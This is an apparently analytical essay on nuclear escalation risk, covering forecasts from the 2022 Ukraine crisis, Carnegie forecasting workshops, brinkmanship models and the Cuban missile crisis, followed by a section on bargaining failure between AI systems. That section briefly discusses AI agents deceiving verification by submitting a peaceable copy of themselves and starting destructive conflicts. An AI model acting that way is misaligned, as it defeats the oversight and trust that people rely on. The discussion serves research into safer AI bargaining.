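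Accounts disagree about the condition. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), citing a different journalist, describes it as the collapse of Russian lines in southern Ukraine. A New York Times article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page describes it as a Ukrainian breach of Crimea's defences. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis*, quotes the assessment as "fifty percent or higher".

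Each of these versions is compatible with the much lower public forecasts, because the 50% applies only if the condition is met. If all the risk came from an encirclement at Kherson, a 32% chance of encirclement would give Samotsvety's 16%, and a 10% chance would give Good Judgment's 5%. Russia withdrew its troops before Ukraine could surround them, so the 50% estimate was never tested.

Other forecasters thought Russian defeats were much less likely to lead to nuclear use. UnHerd (2022) published forecasts by the Swift Centre, whose members gave Ukraine an 18% chance of retaking both Donetsk and Luhansk, the two eastern regions, within six months. If that happened, they saw only a 1.2% chance of Russian nuclear use in the following 30 days. Their forecast was about Russia losing two regions rather than an army, and the intelligence agencies reportedly had information about conversations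 inside the Kremlin. Even so, a 40-fold difference between the estimates is hard to explain by the wording alone.

American officials acted on the estimate. President Biden sent Putin a warning of "catastrophic consequences", Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin confronted his Russian counterpart by phone, and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed to warn Putin as well. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether those warnings worked, but if they did, 50% could have been a good estimate of the chance that Russia would have used a nuclear weapon without them.

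### The Carnegie workshops

In his critique, Scoblic quoted James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and said of the probability of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude." Acton later helped measure how much experts disagree about that probability. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three one-day workshops held in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, Scoblic among them.

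Each workshop used four scenarios set in 2029, all starting with an incident that killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of the crisis climbing from each of six levels to the next:

| Level | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial incident |
| 1 | 100 more deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
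| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Participants could also assign probabilities to skipping levels. The forecasts covered the whole crisis, with no time limit, so they are estimates of per-crisis probability. Level 3 is broader than it sounds, because a nuclear test outside the adversary's own territory counted. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way to reach it.

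In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching level 5, a nuclear attack on a US state, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. One participant put the chance at about 9% per crisis. If the crisis began afresh every second, that would mean an attack after 11 seconds on average, while another participant's estimate would mean an average wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

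Multiplication explains part of this spread. A participant who thinks each of the five steps has a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, and one who thinks each has a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. But a spread of 20 orders of magnitude over five steps still means that estimates differed by an average factor of 10,000 per step. Kwong and colleagues accept that participants who gave the tiniest estimates probably all meant "this won't happen". They therefore left the extremes out of their main results, but participants still disagreed by many orders of magnitude. The spread was so large that the workshops could not show whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia.

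Participants were also surprisingly sure of how a crisis would escalate. On average, each participant attributed 70–75% of the risk of reaching level 5 to a single path, but in every scenario the group favoured at least five different paths. Participants agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of cases, their forecasts implied that a nuclear war was more likely to end at each level than at the next. Area of expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

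Kwong and colleagues still think forecasting is worth doing. They argue that the uncertainty comes from how little anyone understands escalation, and that giving up on numbers would only hide it. This seems mostly right, but the method probably widened the spread of estimates. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and none could see the others' estimates until they had submitted their own.

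The practical results were modest. Participants tended to recommend the same policies as they would have before the exercise. One exception may be nuclear alerts, since their forecasts implied a 40–45% chance that an alert, if it came, would come before 100 people had died. Kwong and colleagues conclude that forecasting will not reliably tell a leader how a particular decision would change the risk. They want intelligence agencies to report the range of individual estimates behind any consensus figure, which public accounts of the 50% estimate leave out.

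### The odds in a crisis and in an average year

In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes and fought what Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls the first large-scale aerial combat between nuclear-armed states. Bunn lists this conflict with the Cuban missile crisis and the autumn of 2022 as times when the world came closer to nuclear war. He quotes odds for the other two crises but not for this one.

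If we add both recent crises to the three that Steward counted, the record contains five serious crises and no nuclear war, and the 95% upper bound on the per-crisis probability falls from 63% to 45%. That bound is still far too high to help us choose between Scoblic's 25% for a conventional war turning nuclear and the much lower figures that many Carnegie participants gave.

Forecasts made during a crisis are higher than annual averages because the crisis has already begun. Suppose that a crisis with a 16% chance of nuclear use, as Samotsvety estimated in October 2022, comes once every 20 years and that other years carry almost no risk. The long-run average is then 0.8% a year. A government that relied on this average during such a crisis would underestimate the danger by a factor of 20. Applying the 16% to every year would overestimate the long-run risk by the same factor.

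The estimate also depends on which event is being forecast. Samotsvety put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a year of Russian use at 9.6%, so the 16% chance of Russian use implies a 1.6% chance of the wider conflict. Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gives a similar figure, 11%, for an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days. If such a crisis happens once every 20 years, a 1.6% risk per crisis averages 0.08% a year. That is close to the tournament participants' estimate for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, although a nuclear conflict could spread beyond Ukraine and kill far fewer people.

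A per-crisis probability also depends on when in the crisis forecasters estimate it. The American estimate reportedly rose from 5% to 50% as Russia's position worsened, and Scoblic's 25% applies only after NATO and Russian troops have begun killing each other. Most confrontations never get that far, so the chance of war estimated at the first threat must be lower. How much lower depends on how often leaders back down before fighting starts.

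## Why nuclear states run a risk of war that neither wants

Suppose two states both have a second-strike capability, meaning each can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. If one threatens nuclear war unless it gets its way, the other has good reason not to believe it, because carrying out the threat would mean the first state's own destruction. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Robert Powell (2003) asks why either state can still use its arsenal to put pressure on the other.

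The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard answer in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can credibly threaten to do something that might lead to one. Schelling (1980) calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener says, in effect, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

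His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. The danger has to be real, so a government can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something, such as sending troops into a disputed area, that makes everyone less sure they can keep events under control.

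The element of chance comes from how governments work. Officials act on incomplete evidence, subordinates use delegated authority, messages get lost, people panic, and a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room. Schelling therefore describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where nobody knows the exact risk of falling. In brinkmanship, a state steps onto that slope while roped to its opponent, so both may fall.

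A small risk of disaster can work better than a certain one when a state wants an opponent to undo something it has already done. The opponent has to face the danger while it decides, and a certain disaster might strike before it had time to comply. A 1% risk of war per week gives the opponent time to comply, and adds up to about 4% over a month.

### The largest risk worth running

Let *W* be the value of winning the confrontation, *B* the value of backing down and *D* the value of disaster. If a side presses on at a risk *r* of disaster, and is sure to win if disaster doesn't strike, it can expect (1 − *r*)*W* + *rD*. That is at least as good as backing down when

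*r* ≤ (*W* − *B*)/(*W* − *D*).

Powell derives the same limit and calls it the state's resolve.

| Situation | *W* | *B* | *D* | Largest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0 | −990 | 1% |
| Backing down is humiliating | 10 | −90 | −990 | 10% |
| Disaster is half as bad | 10 | 0 | −490 | 2% |
| Disaster is a hundred times worse | 10 | 0 | −99,990 | 0.01% |

In the starting case, a leader who regards nuclear war as 99 times as bad as winning is good should accept up to a 1% chance of war to win. Making retreat more painful raises that limit quickly. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) lists as one mistake that Kennedy and Khrushchev each committed to positions in the month before the crisis that later limited their options. An opponent with a tolerable way out has less reason to run risks. According to *Pathways to Disaster*, a set of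 lecture slides (Bunn, 2022), Kennedy learned from the crisis to always offer the adversary a face-saving way to back down.

Protection against a disaster can also make a state willing to run a greater risk of it. Powell argues that unless American missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably increase the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because a better protected government would press its interests harder.

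### When neither side knows the other's limit

The formula explains why a leader might accept some risk of war, but not why two leaders would ever have to run that risk. If both knew which side would accept less risk, that side would know it would lose and give way at the start, before there was any danger. In Powell's model, crises happen only when it is unclear which side will accept more risk, so that each can hope to outlast the other.

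In the starting case, suppose the next step in a crisis adds a 0.1% risk of disaster. That risk lowers a leader's expected value by about one point, and the leader gains ten points if the opponent gives way. The step is therefore worth taking if the opponent is at least 10% likely to give way in response. Both leaders may believe this about each other at the same time. If both are tougher than expected, neither gives way and they face the same choice again.

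When deciding whether to take another step, neither side counts the risk it has already survived. As long as each still sees a 10% chance that the other is about to quit, they can take 20 steps that each carry a 0.1% risk of disaster, for a total risk of about 2%. That is twice the 1% either would have accepted at the outset for a certain win, even though neither has made an irrational choice. Usually the crisis ends because one side concludes from the other's persistence that it is unlikely to win, but occasionally the disaster happens first.

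Powell compares nuclear brinkmanship to an auction in which both bidders pay the losing bid. The bids are amounts of risk, and both sides run the risk reached when the first of them quits. In one illustrative case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the most risk the other will accept is 10% or less. A state that would itself accept up to 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out longer would make victory only slightly more likely, not certain. The danger is greatest when the two states seem equally resolved, and it falls when one is clearly more resolved than the other.

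As Powell summarizes, the economist Barry Nalebuff found in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) that the total risk the two sides run does not depend on how quickly the danger grows. States quit sooner when each day of a crisis is more dangerous and hold out longer when it is safer. A leader who would have quit after three days at a 1% daily risk stays in for about six days at 0.5%. The result holds only if leaders know roughly how dangerous each day is, which they did not during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

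### The Cuban missile crisis

In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of which could reach Washington. It had very few missiles at home that could hit the United States, so the 40 or so planned for Cuba were a large addition. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) write in *We haven't got but one more day* that Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, and meant to use them that November as leverage over West Berlin.

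An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites in mid-October. For the first few days Kennedy's advisers seriously discussed only military attacks, from an air strike on the missiles to a full invasion. Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade. He announced it on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union stop its shipments and remove the missiles already in Cuba. The blockade was mild enough for Kennedy to carry out, and it began to rock the boat, in Schelling's terms, by putting American and Soviet crews in places where something could go wrong.

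During the Cuban missile crisis, neither government knew what the other would settle for. Soviet leaders had decided before Kennedy's speech not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October they were willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, though they also agreed to look for a better deal. The US government knew none of this. Soviet leaders noticed that the US Navy was letting civilian ships through and that a prominent American columnist had suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey. Both seemed to be signs that they could ask for more.

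On 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers took the second letter as a sign that hard-liners were putting pressure on Khrushchev or had even taken control, but the Soviet leadership had approved both letters. By then the Americans were planning an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday.

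The Americans did not know that B-59 and other Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59 to the surface. According to Bunn, the temperature aboard was over 110 degrees Fahrenheit, sailors were passing out, and the officers, who had no way to contact Moscow, believed that war had begun.

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to a crew member who spoke at a conference in 2002, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and this safeguard worked as intended when one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In a 2021 history that Dixit and colleagues summarize, the submarine surfaced, American planes dropped flares to light their photographs, and the captain thought he was under attack. He ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology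 and told the captain, but he was still outside to see it only because a signals officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight.

That same day Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately offered the Soviet ambassador a deal. If the Soviet Union removed its missiles and bombers, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would take its missiles out of Turkey after a few months. The part about Turkey would be void if the Soviets mentioned it in public. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine, but an open trade would have been awkward for Turkey, which was expected to see them as a matter of prestige. On the morning of 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

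### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and later between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100. They reasoned that the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, so any rational Soviet leader would back down. Ellsberg later decided that the senior officials' much higher estimates had been right, because people at his level had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

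Kennedy's odds are hard to reconcile with what he did. If winning was worth 10 and backing down 0, a one in three risk of war made sense only if war was no worse than −20, which is far too mild for nuclear war. He may have been thinking of a smaller war, or have realized only towards the end how high the risk was. He also had reason to think that backing down could lead to war, because he expected Khrushchev to use the missiles to force the Western powers out of Berlin. If backing down had meant, say, a 25% chance of war later, standing firm at a one in three risk would have raised the chance of war by only about eight percentage points.

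Dixit and colleagues tried to estimate the risk of disaster over the whole Cuban missile crisis, using a 13-day model in which either side can concede each day. If neither does, the probability of disaster that day starts at 1% and rises to 100% on 28 October, when they assume the American invasion plans would have gone ahead. The total risk in the model is nearly 60%.

This figure depends heavily on the inputs, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. The daily risks are guesses based partly on Kennedy's own odds, so the result can't confirm those odds. The model also assumes that nuclear war is at most ten times as bad as losing the confrontation. They report that setting this maximum anywhere from five to 20 makes little difference. But if the maximum is 1,000 times and nothing else changes, their equations imply that at least one side would concede on the first day more than nine times out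 of ten, which keeps the total risk below 10%. Leaders who dreaded nuclear war that much and understood the danger would not have held out for two weeks. Dixit and colleagues suggest that both sides may have underestimated the risk until the last two days.

### A success or a near failure

The bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis succeeded in that the two governments found terms both preferred to war. Both were also careful. Moscow ordered the ships carrying its longer-range missiles to stop or turn back, and in the second week Kennedy kept choosing the mildest option his advisers discussed.

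But the Soviet leadership was already willing to withdraw for a no-invasion promise on Thursday 25 October, before the most dangerous days of the crisis. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to the final terms that day than on Sunday, because a nervous submarine captain could have started a war in between. In that sense the bargaining did fail, since both sides ran an avoidable risk of war, although war happened not to break out.

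It is less clear that they could have avoided the delay. Neither could credibly tell the other how far it was prepared to go, because a bluffer would have said the same thing. The danger may also have done more than the private offer to produce the settlement, since Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw the missiles before the offer reached him. Katzenstein (2025) argues in *The Missiles of 1962* that by the end both leaders had come to see accidental war as their common enemy, and rejects the traditional story that the Soviet Union backed down.

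### A risk that leaders partly choose

If these models are even roughly right, the yearly risk of nuclear war depends on what leaders want, how much they fear war and how well they can judge each other, not just on their weapons. Suppose a serious crisis occurs every 20 years. If the risk of war typically reaches 1% before one side gives way, crises contribute 0.05% a year to the chance of war. If leaders with the same weapons typically let the risk reach 5%, crises contribute 0.25% a year.

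In a later version of the theory, leaders also choose how much military force to use. More force improves a challenger's prospects but makes the conflict more likely to escalate beyond either side's control. Powell finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolute than the challenger.

An average over the whole nuclear age therefore mixes periods in which leaders faced quite different choices. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks the reassuring view of deterrence rests mostly on the second half of the Cold War. By then, each superpower had learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba what the other would not tolerate. Powell warns that this calmer period may be a poor guide to a crisis involving a new nuclear state, whose limits nobody has yet learned.

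Leaders can also underestimate the risk of war after a crisis that ends without one. Schelling points out that someone who creates a crisis and escapes war has little reason to conclude that the risk was small, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe.

### Whether fear keeps leaders away from the brink

Deterrence optimists think the chosen level of risk is tiny. The best known of them, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states is almost zero because leaders fear it too much to come close to it. The formula gives this view some support. If disaster is a hundred times worse than in the starting case, the largest risk worth running falls from 1% to 0.01%.

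The missile crisis is hard for the optimists to explain. Katzenstein notes that the United States had a 17 to 1 advantage in nuclear weapons, which should have deterred Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded from the records that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it. He also concluded that they accepted some risk of such a war and deliberately used that risk to influence Moscow.

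The Soviet leadership had ruled out war before the public phase of the crisis began, which suggests that fear restrained leaders quickly once the danger became obvious. But the leaders' intentions were not enough to control what their forces did.

### Accident and misperception

Other writers think most of the danger comes from events that no leader chose. Katzenstein emphasizes that submarine captains and base commanders were crucial in stopping escalations caused by organizational or technical failures. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, explicitly ordered a gentler blockade of Cuba, but the navy mostly followed its standard procedures. General Curtis LeMay had nuclear bombers fly past their usual turning points towards the Soviet Union without the president's knowledge. The Soviet officer who shot down an American U-2 over Cuba had interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.

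Misperception can be dangerous even when neither side is trying to win anything. Schelling imagines a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In Schelling's first model of the problem, however, such fears usually didn't reinforce each other. The fear of a surprise attack either left the chance of war unchanged or made war certain.

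Schelling's reaction to the Cuban missile crisis shows how easy it was to misjudge the danger. He was delighted at the humiliation he expected Khrushchev to suffer and, according to Katzenstein, could not understand why the president's circle was so anxious. Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba, but he couldn't weigh the risk of a nuclear torpedo he didn't know existed. False alarms in quiet years add to the danger even though no leader has chosen to run a risk.

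Brinkmanship and accidents are compatible explanations, because brinkmanship frightens an opponent only if accidents can happen. Leaders who choose to enter a crisis therefore make accidents more dangerous, whether or not they realize it.

What safety measures achieve depends on how much of the risk leaders can see. By Nalebuff's reasoning, if both sides knew about a safeguard, their leaders would act more boldly and cancel out its benefit. But Kennedy didn't know about B-59's torpedo, so a rule requiring three officers to agree before firing it could not have made him bolder.

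## Whether the causes of bargaining failure carry over to AI systems

Kennedy and Khrushchev ran a risk of war partly because neither knew what the other would settle for. More capable negotiators with better tools might have found out. Whether AI systems would do better depends on what causes conflict in the first place, and Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives a list of causes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

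The list builds on Fearon's two main reasons rational states fight: they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or they cannot rely on each other to keep a deal. Fearon assumed that states with neither problem would settle on some agreement. Clifton drops this assumption and adds miscoordination, in which acceptable agreements exist but each side holds out for a different one. Clifton also considers agents that don't mind conflict, or even want it.

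Clifton argues informally that the list is complete for agents that maximize expected value, apart from a few implausible cases. The list covers only conflicts that agents choose, so it excludes false alarms and unauthorized launches.

### Private information

In Fearon's example, two states can split $100 or fight, with an even chance each of winning it all. Suppose war would cost A $20 and B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. B will concede up to $60 if its costs are low and up to $90 if they are high. A can therefore demand $60 and be certain to get it, or demand $90 and risk a war with an expected value to A of $30. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × $90 + 0.3 × $30 = $72, so A should demand $90 and accept a 30% chance of war.

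B could prevent this war by proving that its costs are low. Saying so would not work, because B would say the same if they were high. Giving proof can also be dangerous. Fearon writes that Russia's leaders were almost certain of beating Japan in 1904, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The Soviet government likewise kept its battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba secret in 1962.

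An AI system might be able to let a rival inspect a copy of it, whereas no government can let a rival inspect its leaders' minds. If agents can prove how strong they are, secrecy can end without any agreement to disclose. The strongest agents prove their strength, everyone infers that those that haven't are weaker, and the next strongest then have a reason to prove theirs.

This process can stop if proof also exposes a weakness. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) imagine a country with a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Its rival would attack the spot if it knew the location, but won't guess, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. Inspectors sent to measure the country's army would also find the spot, so the country keeps them out. If the rival thinks the army is probably weak, it demands so much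 that a country with a strong army would rather fight than accept.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent commits to reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has committed to reveal its own and to carry out a particular settlement. Any other counterpart learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that such commitments can make any efficient settlement an equilibrium, provided each agent gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from the settlement alone. To stop two agents waiting for each other forever, each agent's program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise checks whether the other cooperates.

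The agents could do this by placing copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code but report only what the agents had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

The obvious objection is that an agent could submit a peaceable copy while a different version controlled its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show that the shared code really governs an agent's behaviour. They add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so separately trained systems might not understand each other's commitments without help from their developers. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously prevent such deception, because it would help agents forge copies as well as detect forgeries.

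Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design more transparent successors, and that a system in a close race may choose not to spend time on transparency. So although AI could make private information a much weaker cause of conflict than it was in 1962, it seems safer to assume no improvement for the first powerful systems.

### Commitment problems

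Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide now and another $100 later, and whoever wins a war today takes both sums. War costs each side $20. B has a 70% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance later.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole $100 today. In the second round, a war will be worth 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0 to B, so A will have no reason to give it anything. B therefore attacks, even though both would prefer a deal that gave B $100 now and $30 later. A would promise the $30 but would have no reason to pay it once A was strong.

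According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives the nuclear example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

AI systems might have a remedy that states lack. Clifton suggests that two of them could build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. In the example, the successor would therefore pay B the $30. Each side would still have to check the successor and confirm that the other had shut down its old system, which brings back the verification problem.

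The remedy also takes time, and AI may shift power quickly. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve steadily with more data and computing power, gain some abilities suddenly, and speed up their own improvement. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, because B could do better by waiting if its chance of winning fell only from 70% to 60%. It could then expect $40 in the second round, and waiting could be worth up to $140, compared with $120 from attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and describes commitment problems as a greater danger than private information.

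Fearon notes that the problem may ease if states can reliably transfer the sources of military power. A rising AI system could hand over some of its chips, but a better algorithm is hard to give up because the system can keep a copy.

A large advantage from striking first can also make promises of peace unreliable. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. With war costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, a deal that neither side wants to break exists only if

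*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

When war costs each side a fifth of the prize, no deal is better for both sides than striking first if doing so raises a side's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. If war would cost the two sides together more than the whole prize, as a large nuclear war would, no first-strike advantage is big enough to rule out such deals, unless striking first also spares the attacker most of those costs.

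Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's third and least favoured cause, a prize that nobody can divide, is really a commitment problem too. Two countries could hold a lottery for a holy site, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so. AI systems that could make binding promises would not have this problem.

Better commitment could remove all conflicts caused by commitment problems, but a small improvement might do harm. Clifton says that more credible commitments could embolden agents to threaten more often, and that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this. Early on, fast shifts in power would probably make commitment problems worse between AI systems than between nuclear states. Later, successor systems bound by treaties might make these problems much milder.

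### Incompatible commitments

The most worrying kind of miscoordination is two binding demands that cannot both be met. It is easiest to see in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
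|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other driver dares. Daring is worth 5 − 14*q* and swerving 3 − 2*q*, so a driver should dare whenever *q* is below 1/6. If both dare one time in six, neither can gain by changing, and they crash in one game out of 36.

Suppose each driver can throw away the steering wheel before looking at the other car. A driver who sees that the other has already done so will swerve, because 1 is better than −9. Committing first is therefore valuable, so the drivers enter a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. If each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other has already committed, throwing away the wheel has an expected payoff of 3.6, compared with 2.8 for keeping it, so both throw it away and crash.

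Both drivers misjudged each other, which could happen even if neither were able to commit. But a driver who had only announced that they would dare could still turn away on seeing the other car. Perfectly credible commitments remove that chance, so the ability to make them would solve the previous problem but makes this one worse. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both still give way in 1962, despite the positions they had taken beforehand, but an AI system that had rewritten its own goals might not be able to.

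AI systems can still fail to reach agreement when each side's commitments depend on the other's. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants choosing a meeting time by submitting programs that can read each other. The assistants' principals prefer different slots but would both accept a third. If each side expects the other's program to ask for its own favourite slot but give way to an unconditional demand, each does best by submitting an unconditional demand. Both do so, and no meeting takes place. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because each side has to choose its program before seeing the other's.

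AI probably makes this cause stronger unless developers take steps to prevent that. Clifton treats this cause as the one that better disclosure and commitment cannot solve.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The drivers could avoid the crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, a deal worth 3 to each. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse, and a driver who isn't confident still has a reason to pretend to be.

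A safe Pareto improvement leaves neither driver worse off, however they would have bargained, so they can accept one without agreeing on who would have won. Making the crash milder is not enough. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −9 and nothing else changed, each would dare 40% of the time. Crashes would become nearly six times as common, and the average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

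Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving all the outcomes in proportion, in a version of Chicken where one player has an extra option:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

A driver should still dare only if the other's chance of daring is below 1/6, so neither has a new reason to be bolder. The gains come from the extra option, which gives one driver 8 and the other nothing. Nobody would choose to receive nothing, but side payments can divide the 8. When both dare, they let chance decide whether they crash, and the probability of a crash is 5/12.

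The plain game contains no such surplus, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outsider. When both players dare, they avoid the crash and give the outsider the 24 points it would have destroyed. This payment leaves each player as badly off as a crash would, so they bargain as before, but they keep what the outsider paid them in advance for the right to receive it. A side facing a catastrophic war, however, may have nothing to hand over that is worth as much as the war would destroy.

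Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless it leaves a market. The company could make its AI agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, and if it carries out the threat, the company is unharmed. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. Further training worked about as well as translating each substitute threat into the ordinary one before the model answered it, and both worked far better than simply instructing the model. But the rival has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, so surrogate goals also depend on verification.

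DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether self-interested agents would adopt an agreed fallback. In their model, each program makes its usual demand and renegotiates only if the demands clash. They prove that an agent loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, provided it is certain that the other won't treat it more harshly for being willing. Choosing the fallback is itself a bargaining problem, but under similar assumptions each side gets at least what its least favourite efficient outcome would give it. In Chicken, each side would get at least 1 instead of −9.

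The proof takes each side's beliefs about the other as given, so it doesn't rule out that a less harmful fallback would lead both sides to demand more, as the milder crash did. The model also assumes that agents can read each other's code perfectly. Safe Pareto improvements are a promising way to limit the damage from incompatible commitments, but they work best between systems that can already trust each other.

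### Fairness and starting beliefs

Torges gives two further reasons why intelligence might not be enough to prevent bargaining failure. The first is that separately built systems may use different rules of fairness. One might favour the largest total gain and another the most equal split. If the first offers the second 30% of a territory, and the second has committed to reject anything below 40%, perhaps to avoid exploitation, they may fight even though both prefer either split to war.

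Torges compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%, while those of Western students usually fell between 42% and 48%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own, though distrust of strangers could explain that.

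The second reason is that systems may start from different beliefs. One may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. These beliefs could come from incidental features of training, such as which opponents a system faced.

One could reply that capable agents would reason their way to agreement, perhaps by looking for a bargaining rule that both find acceptable. Torges concedes that many might do this. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that truly rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. If so, the second problem is either another case of private information or a result of imperfect reasoning.

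Torges answers that training may not favour this kind of reasonableness, and that each rule or set of beliefs benefits one side more than the other. Agents may therefore disagree over which rule to use, and a rule for settling that disagreement would raise the same problem.

Reasoning together should help most where there is plenty of evidence. Suppose one system gives a 50% chance that a threat is genuine and another gives 1%. After one piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if the threat is genuine, their estimates rise to 91% and 9%. Three such pieces, if independent, would bring them to 99.9% and 91%, but a standoff with an unfamiliar opponent may not provide that much evidence.

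Torges thinks developers could settle these matters more easily than their systems could, because developers know less about which rule would favour them and so have less to fight over. This seems right, though it requires rival developers to cooperate before either has seen a failure. Similar training might also produce compatible systems by accident, but Torges notes that even identical training procedures can produce different rules when they start from different random values. This cause of failure could be worse for AI systems than it was for the two governments in 1962, which had had years to learn about each other.

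### Preferences that make conflict cheap

All of this assumes that both sides dislike conflict. A spiteful agent gains something from the other side's losses, which offsets its own. Suppose that in Fearon's example each side values every dollar the other loses at 50 cents. The range of deals that both prefer to war then shrinks from $30–$70 for each side to about $43–$57. If each values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, no deal is better than war for both.

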